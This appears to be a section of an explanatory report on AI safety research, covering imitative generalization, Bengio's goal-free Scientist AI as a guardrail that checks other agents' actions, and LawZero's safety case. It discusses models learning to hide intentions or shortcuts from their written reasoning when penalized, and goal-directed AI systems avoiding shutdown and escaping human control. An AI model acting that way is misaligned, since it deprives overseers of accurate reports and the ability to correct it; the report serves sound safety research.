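The prover-verifier game also put pressure on written reasoning, and Kirchner and colleagues had warned that such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions. But a reader can check a mathematical solution step by step, so the solution is useful even if the model found the answer another way. A statement about whether the model took a shortcut is useful only if it is true, and penalizing that statement can train the model to leave it out. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. To discourage shortcuts, a developer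 can instead look for them in the finished solutions, since leaving a sentence out of the reasoning doesn't hide them there.

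## Proposals for AI systems that must state their theories

A language model's written reasoning may not describe how it found its answer, and Steerling-8B's predictions can bypass its named concepts. Two proposals try to avoid these problems by having a system search for theories first and then base its predictions on them. Both are research plans for AI systems that may come to know more than their human supervisors.

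### Searching for instructions that people can use

Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI on the first proposal, called *learning the prior* or *imitative generalization*. A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. Christiano argues in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, meaning one with a different inductive bias from people's, so the network needs more data and generalizes in ways they wouldn't endorse.

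Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, illustrates the problem with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photos stands on snow, but some in a second, unlabelled set stand on grass. One hypothesis that fits the labelled photos is that a husky is a big, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is that any photo with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. A network may well learn the second hypothesis and then mislabel the huskies on grass. People find the first far more sensible, even if they don't know the breed.

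The system therefore searches for a text z, in this case instructions for labelling photos, that maximizes

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

Here prior(z) is how plausible people find the instructions z, and P(y | x, z) is the probability they give to the correct label y when they look at photo x and assume the instructions are right. The sum covers all the labelled photos. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying a prior by a likelihood, as in Bayes' rule, so the highest-scoring text should lead people to the conclusions they would have reached by studying all the data.

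Suppose people give the wolf description a prior of one in a thousand and the snow rule one in a million. With either text, they give the correct label a probability of 90% on each of 20 photos. In natural logarithms, the wolf description scores −6.9 − 2.1 = −9.0, which is higher than the snow rule's −13.8 − 2.1 = −15.9. But the prior counts only once, while every photo adds a term. If the snow rule led people to give the correct label a probability of 95% instead of 90%, it would have the higher score after about 130 photos. People's sense of what is plausible therefore rules out the snow rule only while the two texts fit the data about equally well.

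People can't score every text the search tries, so two networks learn to imitate them. One predicts how plausible people would find a text, and the other predicts how they would label a photo using that text. Training these networks only requires people to compare pairs and pick the more likely one. As the search moves on to new kinds of text, the researchers collect new judgments and retrain both networks.

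People then use the winning text to label a sample of the new photos, and a final network learns from those labels how to label the rest. The sample includes huskies on grass, so the network never has to extrapolate from snow to grass, because people have already done so using the text.

The text is scored on the predictions people make with it, which is a stricter test than whether it sounds convincing. If a system were rewarded separately for accurate predictions and good explanations, its explanations would not have to be related to its predictions. With imitative generalization, a short enough text would be a compact theory of the final network's labels, and its fidelity would depend on how well that network imitates people. The text might still be unfaithful, because the network could reach the same labels by a different method.

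### Whether people could read and judge the text

Barnes acknowledges that the example is unrealistic, since people could simply consult a guide to dog breeds or study the photos. The method is meant for data too large or complicated for people to learn from directly, and z may then be too long for anyone to read. Barnes hopes that AI assistants could find the relevant parts of z, or that two AI systems could debate its implications in front of a human judge. An interview by Filan (2021) covers how imitative generalization could in turn improve debate, which otherwise works poorly on questions whose answers depend on a huge dataset. But if people need an AI system's help to use z, then z no longer meets this report's definition of a theory.

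Barnes considers it a bigger problem that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Recognizing a dog breed depends partly on unconscious pattern recognition, and it is even less clear what instructions would help a person predict how a protein folds. z could instead be a neural network with written labels on its parts, such as "dog ears" or "fluffy coat". A blind person could hardly identify a husky by following written instructions about individual pixels, but could do it easily from the outputs of labelled detectors, even if the detectors themselves remained black boxes.

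However, the labels might be wrong. If a part that detects snow were labelled "husky", the label would fit the training photos just as well. Barnes expects people to notice that this part responds to snow without any input from the parts for ears or a tail, and to judge the labelled network implausible. They can do so only if the other parts are labelled correctly and are few enough to check, but a large language model can use hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token.

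A related idea, Microscope AI, is to train an ordinary network, extract what it has learned, and let people use that knowledge without deploying the network. Microscope AI would extract a theory after training, whereas imitative generalization searches for a readable one from the start. Both require a readable version of the knowledge to exist. OpenAI's Microscope, a collection of images showing what the units in several vision networks respond to, gives some encouragement. According to Barnes, the team that made it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

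A powerful search may also find texts that mislead its judges. If the imitating networks overrate a text, new human judgments can correct them. But the procedure doesn't correct mistakes in the human judgments, so a text that is persuasive but wrong about the unlabelled cases could keep its high score. The sneaky prover's subtle errors in arithmetic show that training can produce persuasive but wrong text. Debate might help people spot the mistakes, but the method's reliability would then depend on the debate's.

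People are also bad at judging how plausible a scientific claim is, and z might contain thousands of claims that depend on one another. One reply is that they would only have to judge whether a change makes the text more or less plausible. Another is that they could adopt a network's prior wherever they think it is better than their own, though this requires them to be able to tell where it is better.

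The plan also needs networks that imitate people well. Barnes says that otherwise the way the system generalizes will reflect a mixture of human and network abilities. The final network runs only on the kind of cases it was trained on, so people can check a random sample of its labels, which would quickly reveal common errors but might miss rare ones. Barnes calls imitative generalization "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes it as characteristically ambitious, with many details still to work out.

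### Averaging over many theories

Imitative generalization selects one text, although that text can express uncertainty. The second proposal, Scientist AI, keeps many theories at once. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide the system into two parts. A world model generates theories of the data, written as statements about causes and effects in ordinary or formal language. An inference machine uses these theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

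Each theory T receives a weight that depends on its length and on how well it explains the data:

P(T | data) ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(data | T).

The answer to a question is the average of the theories' answers, using these weights:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, T) × P(T | data).

The first formula penalizes length much as symbolic regression does, but in the second, theories that scored almost as well as the best one also influence the answer.

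One intended use of Scientist AI is to check the actions of other AI systems. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. Scientist AI predicts the consequences, and a separate component compares the predictions with safety limits before allowing the installation. Suppose two equally long theories explain the data equally well, but one gives a 1% chance that the patch causes damage and the other gives 90%. Ordinary training does nothing to make a network account for both theories, so it may use only the first and report 1%. Averaging the two gives 45.5%, which would exceed any sensible limit and stop the installation.

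Averaging can also lower an estimate, since a system that used only the second theory would have reported 90%. It makes the system more cautious in the sense that the answer no longer depends on an arbitrary choice between theories. If damage is much worse than delay, a risk of 45.5% is enough to justify waiting.

This protection depends heavily on the weights. If the theory that predicts damage were 10 bits longer, its weight would be 1/1,024 of the other's, and the average would fall to 1.1%. Safety rules can be ambiguous too, so Bengio and colleagues suggest blocking an action if it would be harmful under any sufficiently plausible interpretation of the rules, though someone would still have to decide how plausible an interpretation must be to count.

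Averaging also can't include a theory that the world model never finds. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to a visually impaired person looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They propose starting the system with every existing scientific theory so that it at least doesn't overlook what people already know, but it could still be confidently wrong if the right theory is missing.

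### Why the system should have no goals

An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gain resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system can escape human control only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and its only action would be to give probabilities. It could predict what a person or another AI system will do to reach a goal without having that goal itself.

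The training is meant to enforce this by rewarding the system only for explaining a fixed set of data, not for what happens after somebody reads its answers. The system also keeps no memory between questions. Each question has exactly one correct probability, as long as its assumptions don't contradict the data, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer based on the answer's effects.

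Some answers can still affect the world. An election forecast, for instance, may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues propose asking instead for the probability of an outcome in an imagined world where the forecast has no influence. Removing goals from Scientist AI also doesn't prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer.

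### Readable theories and unreadable answers

The averaging formula takes far too much computation to evaluate exactly, because there are too many possible theories, and even within one theory the answer usually depends on facts that the question leaves out. Thirty unknown yes-or-no facts have more than a billion possible combinations. It is fairly easy to estimate how likely rain is to wet the grass, but inferring rain from wet grass requires considering snow, sprinklers and everything else that could have wet it.

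The inference machine is therefore a neural network that learns to approximate the average, partly from examples generated by the world model. With more computing power, it should come closer to the exact average. In the meantime, Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating its error and setting stricter safety limits where the error may be large. The methods they plan to use had so far worked only on short theories in particular fields.

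A person could read the theories but not the network that turns them into an answer. Bengio and colleagues concede that the intuitive answer to a particular question, which is often more precise, "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare the system to a physicist who knows the laws of fluid flow but judges a liquid's movement by intuition. They also give the example of Go, which has rules that fit on one page but takes a large network to play well. A short theory of the world is therefore not necessarily a theory of the system's predictions.

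Averaging over theories should make Scientist AI cautious, but it also makes the system's answers even harder to work out. Nobody could combine thousands of theories by hand, even if each one fitted on a page.

The theories may also be hard to read. Bengio and colleagues expect that a preference for short theories will favor clear causal explanations like those in human science. But they allow the world model to put a learned predictor inside a theory only if it finds nothing more compact. If Winsberg is right about proteins, a true theory of how they fold might need such a predictor. Short formulas can also be hard to understand, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) in the orbit experiment.

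*AI and World Models* (2026) points out that the short-term plans use neural networks for both parts of the system. It suggests letting the networks propose inferences and having ordinary software verify them, since checking a formal proof is easier than finding one. Verification would make the step from theory to conclusion reliable, but wouldn't show that the theory is true.

### Statements that feed into the answer

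*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that connects explanations to answers more closely. An Explainer proposes statements that might be relevant to a question, and a Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and averages its answer over the possibilities.

Suppose someone asks whether a new drug damages the liver, and the Explainer proposes the statement that the drug blocks a certain enzyme. The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 30%. It puts the risk of damage at 80% if the statement is true and 10% if it is false. The answer is then

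0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

A doctor can check this sum and dispute any of the three probabilities in it. Like Steerling-8B's concepts, the statement contributes to the result, so it is a built-in theory of the last step. But all three probabilities come from a neural network, and the Predictor can also answer without any statements.

The training data would also distinguish facts from claims. For example, the system would record as a fact that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and would treat the claim itself as a separate statement whose truth is unknown. This should lead the Predictor to explain why people write what they do instead of imitating their writing. The paper specifies what the data conversion must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

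Its main result concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that raises the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit even when a guardrail withholds answers that look risky. The proof groups all possible Predictors by their training error and shows that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines long, so the safety case depends on whether R and C are small. Neither can be computed directly in practice.

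To explain why R should be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They note that this number is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

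I think the illustration is misleading, because one fault could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of Predictors treated flattery as harmless, and that were enough to let the harmful replies through, R would be at least 1%. These Predictors would count as dangerous under the paper's definition, which depends on the harm they cause and not on whether they pursue a goal. Training that ignores consequences would remove one reason for such a fault to spread, but the fault could already be common.

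Bengio and colleagues propose testing the claim that R is small by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it. They also acknowledge that the network may encode knowledge it can't express in words, which the Explainer would never state.

### What LawZero has produced so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Canada and Germany have also committed up to $300 million to LawZero. Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other AI systems.

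LawZero's main 2026 publication on Scientist AI is its theoretical safety case. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) describes the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and mentions experiments that could test those assumptions.

LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, either by switching part of it off or by adding random noise, and asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion weights could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. These results add to the evidence that models can report some facts about their internal activity, but they don't test whether a system that averages over theories is more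 cautious or easier to understand.

LawZero promises "fully interpretable and auditable predictions" on its website, a stronger claim than that of the 2025 paper, which acknowledges uninterpretable answers. Reviewers could test this promise on the guardrail planned for 2027 by studying the statements behind some of its decisions and then trying to predict which new actions it will block. LawZero could also test whether averaging across theories helps by running a version of the guardrail that uses only the most probable theory on the same actions and comparing how many harmful ones each version lets through.
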